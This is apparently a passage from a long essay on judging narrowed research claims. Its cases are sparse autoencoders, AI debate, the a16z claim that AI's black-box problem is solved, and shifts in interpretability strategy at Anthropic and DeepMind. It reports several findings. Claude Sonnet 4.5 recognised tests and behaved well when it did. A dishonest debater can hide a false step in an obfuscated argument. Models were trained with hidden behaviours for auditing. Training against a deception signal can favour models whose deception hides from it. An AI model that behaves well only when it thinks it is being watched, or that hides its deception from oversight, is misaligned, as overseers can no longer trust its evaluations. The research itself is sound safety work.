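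The psychologist Paul Meehl (1990) considered the earlier decision of whether a troubled theory is close enough to the truth to be worth amending, or whether researchers should "give it up as a bad job". He answered in another paper that year, *Appraising and Amending Theories*. According to a summary by the blogger ohexel (2025), Meehl thought that a theory earns a defence by having made precise and unexpected predictions that came true, and that the amendments should leave its core alone. Suppose two weather models both miss a storm. One had correctly predicted some rain in April, and the other had predicted each day's rainfall to within a few millimetres for three weeks. Only the second model's record justifies trying to explain the miss, since nearly any model would have been right about April.

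### Three questions to ask about a limit

These ideas can be turned into three questions:

1. Is there a mechanism for the limit? Somebody should be able to explain what goes wrong outside it and why the same thing does not go wrong inside.
2. Does the limit sort results that nobody used to draw it? Write down which side each new result falls on before looking at how it came out.
3. What result would refute the narrow claim? If no result would, the claim is safe because it says too little.

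A team can honestly report a limit that fails all three. It may know only that its method failed on children's medicine, and reporting that without an explanation is better than inventing one. But it should then present the limit as a description of one test, from which a hospital can learn little about other patients.

### Peng and colleagues on unknown concepts

The fullest attempt to put a limit on sparse autoencoders is a position paper. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, argue that SAEs may be less effective for acting on concepts that people already have in mind, but are powerful for discovering concepts that they don't. They sort the main results like this:

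| | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negative: acting on known concepts | Detecting a concept | Is this the name of a basketball player? |
| | Steering a model | Make the model more sycophantic. |
| Positive: discovering unknown concepts | Generating hypotheses | What predicts whether people click on a headline? |
| | Explaining a model's output | What does the model represent when it adds two numbers? |

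They also count a failed attempt to make a model forget dangerous biology among the negative results.

In the first positive result, Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on *embeddings*, lists of numbers that each represent a whole text. They picked the features that best predicted an outcome, such as clicks on a headline, and had a language model describe them. This produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model directly or using older methods based on topics and word counts. In the other, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how a model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and a feature for "rabbit" was already active before the model began the second line. This suggested that the model had planned its rhyme in advance, and the researchers confirmed it by intervening on the model. They used a method closely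 related to the SAE, which Peng and colleagues treat as the same kind of method.

The five people who wrote the position paper were at Cornell and Berkeley, not Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so their narrow claim is not Anthropic backing down from its own claim. They do have a stake in the answer, because the same five had written the paper on generating hypotheses. That paper came out in early 2025, around the same time as the large negative evaluations, so they did not invent that use to rescue SAEs.

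### Is there a mechanism?

Peng and colleagues offer separate explanations for the two main failures, and describe them as speculation. For detection, they point out that an SAE only approximately reconstructs a model's activations, so it loses information. The general principle is a standard result in information theory. If $C$ is a concept, $\mathbf{x}$ the activations and $\mathbf{z}$ the SAE features computed from them, then

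$$I(C; \mathbf{z}) \le I(C; \mathbf{x}),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing tells you about another. Computing features from the activations can't add information about the concept.

This mechanism is real, and DeepMind's test on reconstructed activations supports it for unfamiliar prompts. But it doesn't explain the limit, because the inequality holds for every concept, whether or not anyone named it in advance. If an SAE has lost the information about a concept, it can't help anyone discover that concept either. The inequality also concerns an ideal probe with unlimited data, so it can't explain why Kantamneni and colleagues found no benefit from SAEs when training examples were scarce.

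Peng and colleagues say that prompting works well for steering because developers train models to follow instructions. This explanation is plausible, but it has nothing to do with information loss.

They give a better reason for the limit when they discuss the positive results. People have many good ways to act on a concept once they can name it, but fewer ways to get a long list of precise candidates. Errors also do less harm when you are looking for candidates. If an SAE feature leads you to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, you can label some headlines and check. If the feature misses half of the protest headlines, you lose some time, whereas an alarm with the same fault would miss half of what it was meant to catch.

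This explanation can be tested by comparing SAEs with a language model, which can also produce a list of candidates. If the language model does this equally well, the explanation is wrong, because SAEs don't have the advantage that the limit depends on.

### Does it sort later results?

The results in the position paper's table can't test the limit, since Peng and colleagues used them to draw it. They also cover only four tasks, so a yes-or-no property assigned by coin toss would separate the two successes from the two failures one time in eight. Other properties of the tasks also separate them. For example, both failures come from large-scale evaluations of SAEs, while both successes come from researchers presenting their own methods.

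The best later evidence for the limit comes from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, who had worked on DeepMind's negative results, were coauthors. The team ran texts through Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and used an SAE with about 65,000 features to label each text with the concepts it contained. To compare two sets of texts, they looked for the features whose frequency differed most between them.

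In comparisons of different chatbots' answers, the SAE found larger differences on average than two methods based on language models, which cost two to eight times as much. When the comparisons involved many chatbots, a language model acting as judge also confirmed more of the SAE's hypotheses than of the other methods'. In simpler comparisons, the methods did about equally well.

The team also planted 10 odd texts among 990 ordinary ones, including Croatian texts full of emojis. The SAE recovered the planted patterns, while a language model found them only when the texts were in certain orders. In real training data for a model called Tulu 3, the SAE revealed that answers to mathematical prompts often included the phrase "I hope it is correct", which the language-model baseline missed. This is a good example of discovery because the team then showed that Tulu 3 had learned this pattern and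 sometimes used the phrase when answering coding questions. However, Jiang and colleagues built the language-model baselines themselves and mostly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they had chosen for its low cost.

Another of their tasks doesn't fit the new limit. They searched for texts with a given property, such as "model stuck in repetitive loop". Ordinary embeddings returned a text *about* repetitive loops, while the SAE returned one that repeated itself. Across six collections of 10,000 texts each, the SAE generally matched or beat the other search methods. By the standard of Peng and colleagues, the property is a known concept because the user supplies it. But a person searching this way has no labelled examples and so can't train a probe, which suggests that the availability of labels may matter more than whether the concept is known.

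Sengupta, Marini and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, report a result that goes against the limit on the discovery side. In their system, one language-model agent proposes hypotheses and another tests them and sends back the results. They compared it with the SAE method of Movva and colleagues on ten tasks, such as detecting deception and predicting which arguments persuade people. With GPT-4o making the predictions, average accuracy across the 16 columns of results was 78.2% for the new system and 67.2% for the SAE method. Without any hypotheses, GPT-4o averaged 69.6% and beat the SAE method in 12 of the 16 columns.

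Sengupta and colleagues were promoting a competitor. Predictive accuracy is also an indirect measure of discovery, because a useful new hypothesis might predict only a few cases. Five of the tasks had fewer than 1,000 examples, which may be too few for an SAE to learn from. But on their largest dataset, with 40,000 US Congress speeches for training, the SAE method scored only 0.2 percentage points higher than plain prompting (73.9% versus 73.7%).

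The speeches also revealed a weakness in the argument that errors do little harm. The SAE method identified "I ask unanimous consent" as a strong sign of a Republican speaker ($p < 0.001$). But the phrase is used mostly by whichever party holds the majority, and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. Once Sengupta and colleagues controlled for the session, the phrase no longer predicted the speaker's party, and in sessions with a Democratic majority the effect reversed. Checking the hypothesis on more speeches from the same collection would not have caught this error.

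The closest test in AI safety is *AuditBench* (2026), a set of 56 language models that researchers trained to have hidden behaviours. An AI agent has to find these behaviours using different tools. It did best with black-box tools, which only send prompts to a model and read its answers, although white-box tools, which look inside the model, sometimes helped. This is a discovery task, so given the new limit, we would expect SAEs to do well. But the result is about white-box tools as a group, so it is only weak evidence about SAEs.

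Together, these tests support the claim that SAEs can find things nobody specified, often cheaply, but not the general claim that SAEs discover more than language models do.

### What would refute it?

The answer depends on what "unknown" means. For Peng and colleagues, a concept is known if it is an input to the task and unknown if it is an output. This definition is clear but modest. Two of the concepts their method found in headlines were cats and climate change. Everybody knows these concepts, and the possible discovery is that they predict clicks. Nanda's "unknown unknowns", which nobody had thought to look for, are harder to find and matter more for safety. Someone who defends SAEs using Peng and colleagues' definition should not then take credit for finding unknown unknowns.

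The paper also changed between versions. The 2025 preprint's full title was *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Peng and colleagues titled the ICML 2026 version *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. In the preprint's abstract, they wrote that their distinction "cleanly separates" the negative and positive results, but they dropped "cleanly" from the conference abstract. They also changed "while SAEs may be less effective" on known concepts to "even if SAEs may be less effective".

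The new wording fits the evidence better, especially the search results of Jiang and colleagues. It also fits the body of the preprint, where Peng and colleagues had written that better methods might make SAEs more competitive on known concepts. The old title was therefore stronger than the text. But dropping "Not to Act on Known Concepts" also makes the claim harder to refute, because success on a known concept no longer counts as evidence against it.

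The remaining claim is about discovery, but "powerful tools" is too vague for any experiment to contradict. A testable version would name a comparison, such as "On datasets with planted differences, an SAE finds more of them than a language model with the same budget." *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) has a suitable design. It compares SAE-based methods with direct prompting, and includes an upper reference in which a language model is given 20 examples from the two sides of each true difference. If prompting came as close to that reference as SAEs did on most datasets, that would be strong evidence against the narrow claim.

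Three of the same researchers have since made predictions that are easier to check. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a model's representations are built from a fixed set of basic features. They derive mathematically that larger SAEs should recover more of this set, beginning with the most common features. This contradicts the usual view that features are unstable and that broad ones split into narrower ones as an SAE grows. On their theory, a broad feature that disappears in a larger SAE should come back in one that is larger still.

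They trained SAEs with between 512 and about 131,000 features on two embedding models. About 70% of the features in an SAE of size 4,000 had a match in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for a standard statistical method. Some broad features did disappear and return.

This is only partly the kind of record Meehl wanted. The return of lost features was unexpected, but a prediction that "many" features will match is imprecise, since a 40% match might also have counted. The results matter for discovery because a list of concepts is more believable if it doesn't depend on which SAE produced it. They don't show whether SAEs do better on unknown concepts than on known ones.

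### AI debate and its named assumption

Research on AI debate contains a limit of the kind Lakatos preferred. Debate is a proposal for *scalable oversight*, or supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't check directly. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei introduced it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a human judge decides which was more truthful and useful. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie. In a small experiment, a judge that was given six random pixels of a handwritten digit identified it 59.4% of the time. When two debaters chose the pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9%.

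They also gave a theoretical argument that a judge who can check only short arguments could settle very hard questions this way if both debaters play perfectly, which real debaters don't. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater divides a false claim into many plausible steps, at least one of which is wrong. The dishonest debater doesn't know which step is wrong, and the honest debater may be unable to find it either, even if sure that the conclusion is false. If one of 100 steps is wrong, challenging a step at random exposes the error 1% of the time. The judge can't reject every long argument, because some true claims need one.

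Saying that debate works except when arguments are obfuscated would have set a limit nobody could use, because a judge can't tell an obfuscated argument from a good one. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras instead changed the rules of debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then picks one and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong, so it no longer has to find the mistake.

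They prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent, as long as the argument is *stable*. Roughly, this means that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not change the answer much. If a conclusion needs all of 100 independent steps to be true, lowering each probability from 1 to 0.99 lowers the conclusion's from 1 to

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

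If a conclusion depends instead on the average of 100 separate pieces of evidence, the same change moves that average by only 0.01, so the guarantee can cover this kind of argument but not the first.

This limit has a reason, because a step in the proof requires it. It also implies that, in new cases, debates over long chains of argument should go wrong more often than debates over conclusions with several independent supports. An experiment that contradicted this prediction would not refute the theorem, but it could show that the theorem's assumptions describe real debaters badly.

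A drawback is that some of the questions people most want to settle may have no stable argument. A long mathematical derivation can fail because of one step, and a claim that a large program has no security hole can fail because of one line. Anyone relying on the guarantee for such a question first has to find an argument with enough independent support. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras state the condition "under certain stability assumptions" in their abstract, so readers at least know what to look for.

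## Checking whether the broad claim returns, and who repeats it

A silent retreat becomes a motte-and-bailey retreat when the same people make the broad claim again without new evidence. A hospital that believed in the medical monitor has been misled once after a silent retreat, but if the broad claim returns, the hospital may buy the monitor because of it, even though the claim has already failed.

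You have to wait to see whether the broad claim returns, because a team benefits from making it only on certain occasions. A team whose method has just lost to a word list gains little by calling the method a "safeguard" in its next workshop paper, where the reviewers know about the test. It gains more by using the word in next year's grant application, where readers may never have heard of the test.

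### How to run the check

1. **Fix the period first.** Start on the day the team narrowed its claim, and allow enough time for a new paper, a funding application and a public announcement, which usually means a year or two. If you leave the end open, you can keep searching until a broad sentence turns up.
2. **Collect what the same people said.** Include abstracts, talks, funding appeals, job notices and press statements. Take a second sample from before the failed test, so that you know how often they used to make the broad claim.
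3. **Mark each statement as broad, narrow, both or neither.** Note the date, the speaker and the audience, and list hopes and forecasts separately. In a newspaper article, a direct quotation belongs to the speaker and the headline to the newspaper.
4. **Write down the evidence given for each broad statement.** If the monitor has since beaten the word list, the team is entitled to the claim.
5. **Have someone else mark a sample** without seeing the names and dates.

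Then count by audience. Suppose the team made 20 relevant statements in the 18 months after its reply:

| Audience | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 11 | 0 |
| Funders and hospitals | 2 | 5 |
| Newspapers | 1 | 1 |

Five of the seven statements to people who might pay for the monitor are broad, although 70% of all the statements are narrow. A reader who saw only the overall figure might think the team had narrowed its claim.

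A single broad sentence in an interview may be a slip, and Shackel's criterion requires a systematic pattern. The simplest response is to point the sentence out to the speaker and see whether they correct it. A broad claim in a grant application is harder to excuse as a slip, since several people normally read the application before it goes out.

Finding no broad claims in a small sample of a team's statements proves little. Suppose a team has returned to the broad claim and makes it in one statement out of five. The chance that a random sample misses it is $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$ with five statements and about 1% with 20. Even 20 statements won't help if they all come from research papers and the team makes the broad claim only to funders.

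### Authors, organisations and fields

"The same people" is easy to apply to one author but hard to apply to a company or a research field. Shackel thought that people who declare that they follow one doctrine can be criticised together, because some may advance the bailey while others defend the motte. The obvious objection is that this blames people for what others said, when a careful scientist often can't stop the company's press office from writing "breakthrough".

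Shackel is right that an audience can be misled even if no individual changes position. A foundation that hears "safeguard" from a company's sales staff and "study tool" from its scientists is no better off than one that hears both from the same person. But this doesn't make the scientists evasive. It helps to keep three findings apart:

| Finding about | Evidence needed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
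| An author | Both claims in that person's own dated words, with no new evidence in between | Whether colleagues did the same |
| An organisation | Both claims in statements that it issued or approved, or that its leaders made on its behalf | Which employees knew or agreed |
| A field | A sample from many groups, chosen before reading, in which both claims are common | Whether any particular person or group retreated |

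A finding about a field describes what an outsider is likely to hear. It can justify more scepticism towards the next announcement, but it is not an accusation against whoever makes that announcement.

Joint papers can provide some of this evidence. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and MIT. They include Neel Nanda and Stephen Casper, the critic who had accused Anthropic of motte-and-bailey claims. When more than 20 people from rival groups publish under that title, it is hard to maintain that the field regards interpretability as solved. But publishing together did not make Nanda and Casper responsible for what each other writes elsewhere. Eight months earlier, they had disagreed in public about who was to blame for a false statement to governments.

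### The a16z memo

That disagreement began with *EIS XIII* (2024), the post in which Casper made his charge against Anthropic. He wrote that the way Anthropic presents its research "seems to have led to" a claim in a policy memo that interpretability had been solved.

The first commenter, Cody Rushing, quoted the sentence he thought Casper meant. It says that advocates of AI safety often call AI models a "black box", but "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". Another commenter, roha, traced the sentence to a letter to President Biden and evidence to the UK Parliament, both from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z).

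The letter dates from no later than 3 November 2023, when McNamara (2023) described himself in *Open Source AI* as one of its signatories. The Press Herald reported that the heads of the AI companies Replit and Mistral also signed it. On 6 December, a partner at the firm made the same claim to a US Senate forum, saying in his *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) that recent advances "have now solved this problem".

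The British document was the firm's *written evidence on Large Language Models* for a House of Lords committee. It shares long passages with the Senate statement, with the countries changed. The firm missed one of these changes, so its evidence to the House of Lords includes the claim that "America's AI leadership is crucial".

The commenters disagreed about who was at fault:

- **Rushing** thought Anthropic's team overstated how useful interpretability was, but had been clear that it was far from solved. He blamed a16z for the error. As evidence he cited the limitations in *Scaling Monosemanticity* and that day's New York Times, where Anthropic's Chris Olah said there were "lots of other challenges ahead of us".
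- **Nanda** agreed and went further, accusing a16z of "bald faced lies to major governments".
- **Casper** called these points "basically fair", but said people still had to ask where the misconception came from. He expected that claims like "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" had contributed.

The dates undermine the evidence on both sides. On 21 May 2024, more than six months after the letter to Biden, Anthropic published the sentence that Casper quoted. The limitations section and Olah's interview came out the same day, so none of the three could have misled or warned the letter's writers.

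*Towards Monosemanticity*, from October 2023, is the Anthropic paper that could have played a part. But its researchers studied only a small model and hedged their conclusions, so even a careless reader could not have taken it to mean "resolved". Neither Casado's statement nor the disputed sentence names a laboratory or a paper, so the link to Anthropic is a guess. A draft, a citation or an account from one of the writers could confirm it.

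Whether a16z lied is also less certain than Nanda's comment suggests. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, written by critics of the firm, collects what people later said about the claim. Nanda said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known it was false. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the letter, said he "hadn't proofread" it and called the sentence "clearly incorrect". When pressed, Casado acknowledged that it wasn't true. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows at the time that it's false. Carmack's explanation suggests he was careless, and Casado's admission doesn't show what he knew in December 2023.

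The firm made a false claim to the White House and the House of Lords, and one of its partners made the same claim to the Senate. As far as these critics know, neither the firm nor any signatory has corrected it with either government. Casado's concession reached people who already knew the claim was wrong, while the officials who might have relied on the claim may never have heard the concession. This counts as a motte-and-bailey retreat only if the firm makes the claim again.

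The signatures also show a difficulty with Shackel's condition. Signing a letter is a very clear declaration of adherence, yet Carmack had not read the sentence closely and said he didn't care much about the issue. McNamara's post praises open-source AI for its transparency but does not repeat the claim that the black-box problem is solved. The signatories can fairly be criticised for signing a letter that contained a false statement, but their signatures don't show that they all believed it.

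Some commenters wanted researchers to take partial responsibility for how others use their work. Ryan Greenblatt thought people systematically overrated the work of Anthropic's interpretability team, and that the team could do something about it. A commenter called "the gears to ascension" thought it somewhat reasonable to ask people to write defensively, so that adversaries can't easily misuse their words, but admitted the effort might not be worth it.

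This seems fair to ask when a misreading is foreseeable and a word or two would prevent it. Such wording probably would not have prevented the memo, whose writers could say the problem was solved without quoting a paper.

### Amodei's essay of April 2025

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay for a general audience. He argues that people must learn to understand AI systems before the systems become overwhelmingly powerful. The essay mixes several kinds of statement, which need separate treatment:

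| Kind | What Amodei wrote | When it can be checked |
|---|---|---|
| Hope | "We are on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way" | Never, without a date and a measure |
| Forecast | He would "bet strongly" on a reliable "MRI for AI" within 5–10 years | 2030 to 2035 |
| Goal | "Interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027 | 2027, if somebody first lists the problems |
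| Achievement | Researchers found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and can now trace a network's thoughts | Now |
| Admitted gap | Even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, and researchers have found few circuits | Now |

For the return test, only reported achievements count as claims about what the method can do, because a forecast can be wrong without anyone having misreported a result. "On the verge" is a borderline case because it also implies how far the research has already come.

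The 30 million figure is too high by Anthropic's own account, because it includes the dead features in its largest SAE. Without them, about 12 million remain. Amodei's later phrase, "millions of concepts", is safer, although the researchers had not shown that each active feature matches a concept.

The claim about tracing thoughts rests on *circuits*, groups of features that act on one another. For example, when a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps to activate one for Austin. Amodei says in his own essay that people have found only a small number of circuits, by hand, so the claim would be accurate with the missing qualifier added: "We can trace some of a model's thoughts."

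He is also careful in what he claims about practical use. In one experiment, a "red team" planted a flaw in a model and several "blue teams" tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of those used interpretability tools productively. This supports the claim that the tools can help an investigation. To show that the tools were needed, he would have had to compare teams with and without them.

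Amodei also advertised jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team, urged rival companies to put more resources into the subject, and wanted governments to adopt transparency rules and controls on chip exports to China. All of these requests depend partly on his admission that nobody understands how AI models work, so the modest statement is not always the one people are reluctant to make. Salvaggio (2025) even accuses the industry, in the subtitle of *The Black Box Myth*, of pretending not to know about AI. The claim that benefits the speaker can vary by audience, so the count needs a separate judgment for each one.

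### Disagreement or change of story?

The month before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind's team announced that it was giving this kind of work lower priority. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) describe the two events one after the other in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. A hostile reader could combine them into a single story in which interpretability researchers admitted failure in March, then promised an MRI for AI in April.

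But DeepMind's researchers had changed their minds, whereas Amodei had never accepted their conclusion, so he had no narrow position to return from. It is fair to complain that his main text omits their negative result and mentions DeepMind only as a company that should invest more. That makes his account one-sided, but it doesn't mean he changed it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also charge that the whole field "continues to reliably generate hype" but has delivered almost nothing. Their examples run from pictures of what excites single neurons, introduced in 2015, to sparse autoencoders. These examples are relevant to how much to expect from the next technique, but they don't show that anyone returned to a failed claim, because different people proposed the techniques and offered new evidence each time. Hendrycks and Hiscott also chose the examples themselves, in an article that recommends a rival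 approach, representation engineering, which they describe as partly their own work.

One might still suspect Anthropic of being cautious with experts and bold with everyone else. A few statements from its staff can be set beside Amodei's essay:

| Audience | Statement | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, April 2024 | The interpretability team asks readers to treat its updates like a colleague's preliminary thoughts | Narrow |
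| Researchers, July 2024 | Olah writes about "The Next Five Hurdles" for the field | Narrow |
| Policy readers | Josh Batson compares a model to a horse that stops without its rider knowing why | Narrow |
| General public, April 2025 | Amodei's essay | Both |

The request for caution comes from an edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that also included a notice of open jobs. Olah's hurdles appeared in the July edition, and Batson was speaking to Lawfare, which covers law and national security. Batson's comparison is as modest as anything in the technical updates, which counts against the suspicion, but four statements are far too few to dismiss it, especially since they weren't chosen at random.

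The two statements from 2024 serve as a baseline. A proper count for 2025 and 2026 would cover everything Anthropic published on the subject, including *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay that Amodei released in January 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. The 2027 goal is the statement most worth following. That goal is to detect most model problems, and the essay in which Amodei set it also gives 5–10 years for a reliable MRI for even very advanced AI. If Anthropic misses the 2027 goal, somebody may answer that Amodei had always said 5–10 years, but an honest account would have to mention both dates.

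## Deciding whether the narrow claim still justifies the money and attention

Funding attracted by a broad claim can continue after people stop repeating the claim, because budgets and research plans often last longer than the hopes behind them. Suppose a foundation gave $2 million to the team with the medical monitor, hoping for a hospital safeguard, but only the study tool remains. The foundation now has to ask whether the grant was reasonable at the time and, separately, whether to make another.

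The answer about the past depends on what the foundation could have known. Say it saw a 10% chance of a safeguard worth $50 million, and otherwise expected a study tool worth $1 million. In millions of dollars, the expected value was

$$0.1 \times 50 + 0.9 \times 1 = 5.9.$$

Funding the safeguard was a reasonable use of $2 million, even though it would probably fail. Once it has failed, another $2 million would buy only a study tool worth $1 million. A second grant of that size would be a mistake, even if everything the team now says about the tool is true.

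With a 1% chance of a safeguard, the expected value would have been only $1.49 million, less than the grant. If the foundation based its 10% estimate on the team's overstated abstract, it made a sensible decision using bad information.

The first $2 million is a *sunk cost*, meaning the foundation can't get it back, so it is no reason to spend more. What the money bought can still count, because the team's next experiment will be cheaper if it now has trained staff and 10,000 labelled answers.

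The foundation also needs to distinguish average value from *marginal* value, which is what the next dollar would add. Suppose $200,000 would pay for the best experiments with the study tool, worth $800,000, and the other $1.8 million would add only $200,000. The first $200,000 returns $4 per dollar and the rest about 11 cents, so the best decision is a small grant. A foundation that looked only at the average return of 50 cents per dollar would give nothing. Supporters of a method can make the opposite mistake by citing a good average that comes from early successes when the next researcher would add little.

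All of this applies to attention as well as money, because a researcher who spends a year on the monitor gives up a year of other work, with or without a grant.

### Why DeepMind put SAEs lower on its list

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reassessed whether SAEs still justified its time, after its SAE probes lost to linear probes. Smith and colleagues wrote that the research community's large investment in SAEs had been "most justified" by the hope that they would transform the rest of interpretability. Since that now seemed less likely, they speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in SAEs.

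This argument is about how much to invest in SAEs. Smith and colleagues said plainly that they did not think SAEs were useless or that everyone should stop working on them. They stopped most of their own research on improving SAEs but kept them as a tool. The distinction makes sense because training an SAE takes a lot of compute up front, so using an existing one can be worthwhile even when building a slightly better one isn't.

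Nanda also told Marks that the probing results were only part of the team's case. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, people should not have such trouble finding a task where SAEs win. The strength of that argument depends on how hard people had looked, and by its own account the team had not looked very hard at first. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that his team spent most of 2024 on SAEs and that he learned little in the first half of that year. The team had been improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations without knowing how much error would be acceptable.

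Smith and colleagues listed the SAE research they still considered valuable:

- finding out which faults hold SAEs back on practical tasks, and whether anyone can fix them;
- training SAEs of acceptable quality much more cheaply, or getting similar results from other methods;
- using SAEs to investigate mysterious failures in models.

They cited Matryoshka SAEs as an example of progress on a known fault. A small change to the training loss had substantially reduced feature absorption, in which a broad feature fails to activate on some cases because a narrower feature activates instead. They could imagine returning to SAE research if someone made enough progress of this kind. In the meantime, they planned to study models deliberately trained to deceive, models that reason at length before answering, and the differences between models.

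Some people had expressed doubts about whether the earlier investment was reasonable. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 forum post, argued that whatever you want to do with interpretability, you can probably do better without it. A commenter on DeepMind's later announcement, apparently Dan Hendrycks, said he had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of safety problems for similar reasons, and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

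Foreseeing that a method will probably fail doesn't show that trying it was a mistake. The foundation in the example expected a 90% chance of failure and was still right to pay. To show that the investment in SAEs was unreasonable from the start, a critic would have to argue that the chance of a transformation was too small to justify the cost, and few people recorded an estimate of that chance at the time. DeepMind's researchers instead criticise themselves for not testing SAEs on practical tasks earlier, which could have helped them decide sooner whether to continue.

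### Pragmatic interpretability

The team went further in December 2025, when Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering", the attempt to explain a whole network in detail. Nanda had already given up hoping for a full explanation when he recorded an interview with Wiblin (2025) that July. The episode's introduction suggests that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, combined with other techniques, should be enough to muddle through.

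Under the new approach, researchers start with a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then choose a *proxy task*, something they can measure on today's models that should track progress towards the goal. They try the simplest methods first, even if those involve no interpretability. People may still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to check after about two weeks whether it has led to anything they can demonstrate.

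Their main example is Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a *steering vector* for test awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda says the vector came from the difference between a single pair of prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. SAEs did no better than this simple method, although in 2024 he and his colleagues would have predicted that SAEs would make such steering easier.

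The 8% figure calls for some caution. Nanda, Engels and colleagues say in a footnote that the vector might also contain concepts related to misalignment, so subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour it seemed to reveal. They don't think this happened.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that *more* researchers who share its goals should work pragmatically, but says that ambitious research need not stop. Its appendix accepts that the biggest breakthroughs may come from undirected curiosity, but argues that researchers do too much of this kind of work relative to its value because many of them enjoy it. The paper answers the question of whether this is just giving up with "Maybe?", and then yes, in the strict sense of no longer aiming for complete reverse-engineering.

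Whether the next researcher should switch depends on how many people already do each kind of work, and they say it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded. Their best example also complicates their advice, because Lindsey told them that he finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful during the research. They consider his team unusually successful at open-ended exploration and think most readers should keep to stricter limits.

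### The case for the ambitious goal

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares the pragmatic approach to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. He compares full understanding to using a proper debugger, which can show all at once that several assumptions were wrong. He also expects future AI systems to look very different from today's, so a method that works for unknown reasons may stop working on them without warning. People who understand why the method works are more likely to notice that it is about to fail.

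Gao disputes the idea that ambitious research can't measure its progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a small language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But they did this by training new models to be easy to interpret, not by interpreting the models that companies sell. Gao acknowledges the difference and guesses that the technique will extend to existing models. He also admits that full understanding may be impossible, but defends the attempt because the point of research is "to make big bets with big payoffs".

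One commenter replied that nobody can fully understand an AI system, because it contains more detail than a person can hold. Even a perfect answer to one question would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it. If the aim is only to get more reliable answers than pragmatic methods give, the commenter saw no reason to call it "ambitious". The commenter still liked most of the research and wanted it in the overall portfolio, which is consistent with this objection. But Gao's argument from big payoffs is about full understanding, so a funder who expects only more reliable answers shouldn't count that payoff.

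Another commenter made a better argument for the ambitious side. Pragmatic researchers usually find a signal inside a model, such as a direction for deception, and developers then use it to choose or train better models. This favors models whose deception doesn't show up in the signal, so the method gradually becomes less useful. Deeper understanding might let people correct the cause of the deception instead. If that is right, tests on current models underrate ambitious research, because its advantage would appear only after simpler methods had stopped working.

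### Track records

Hendrycks and Hiscott want the field to shrink. Besides listing disappointing techniques, they argue that a short explanation of a large model can't be complete. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. Compressing that much means leaving out the rare cases, where many dangers lie. They add that if a model were that simple, its developers could have built a far smaller one.

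This is a strong objection to explaining everything at once, but an explanation can be useful without covering every case, as the steering of Sonnet 4.5 illustrates. That example fits Hendrycks and Hiscott's view quite well, because using a single direction in a model's activations is closer to the approach they favour than to tracing circuits.

They conclude that the attention interpretability gets should be "helped or harmed by its track record", not driven by the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them.

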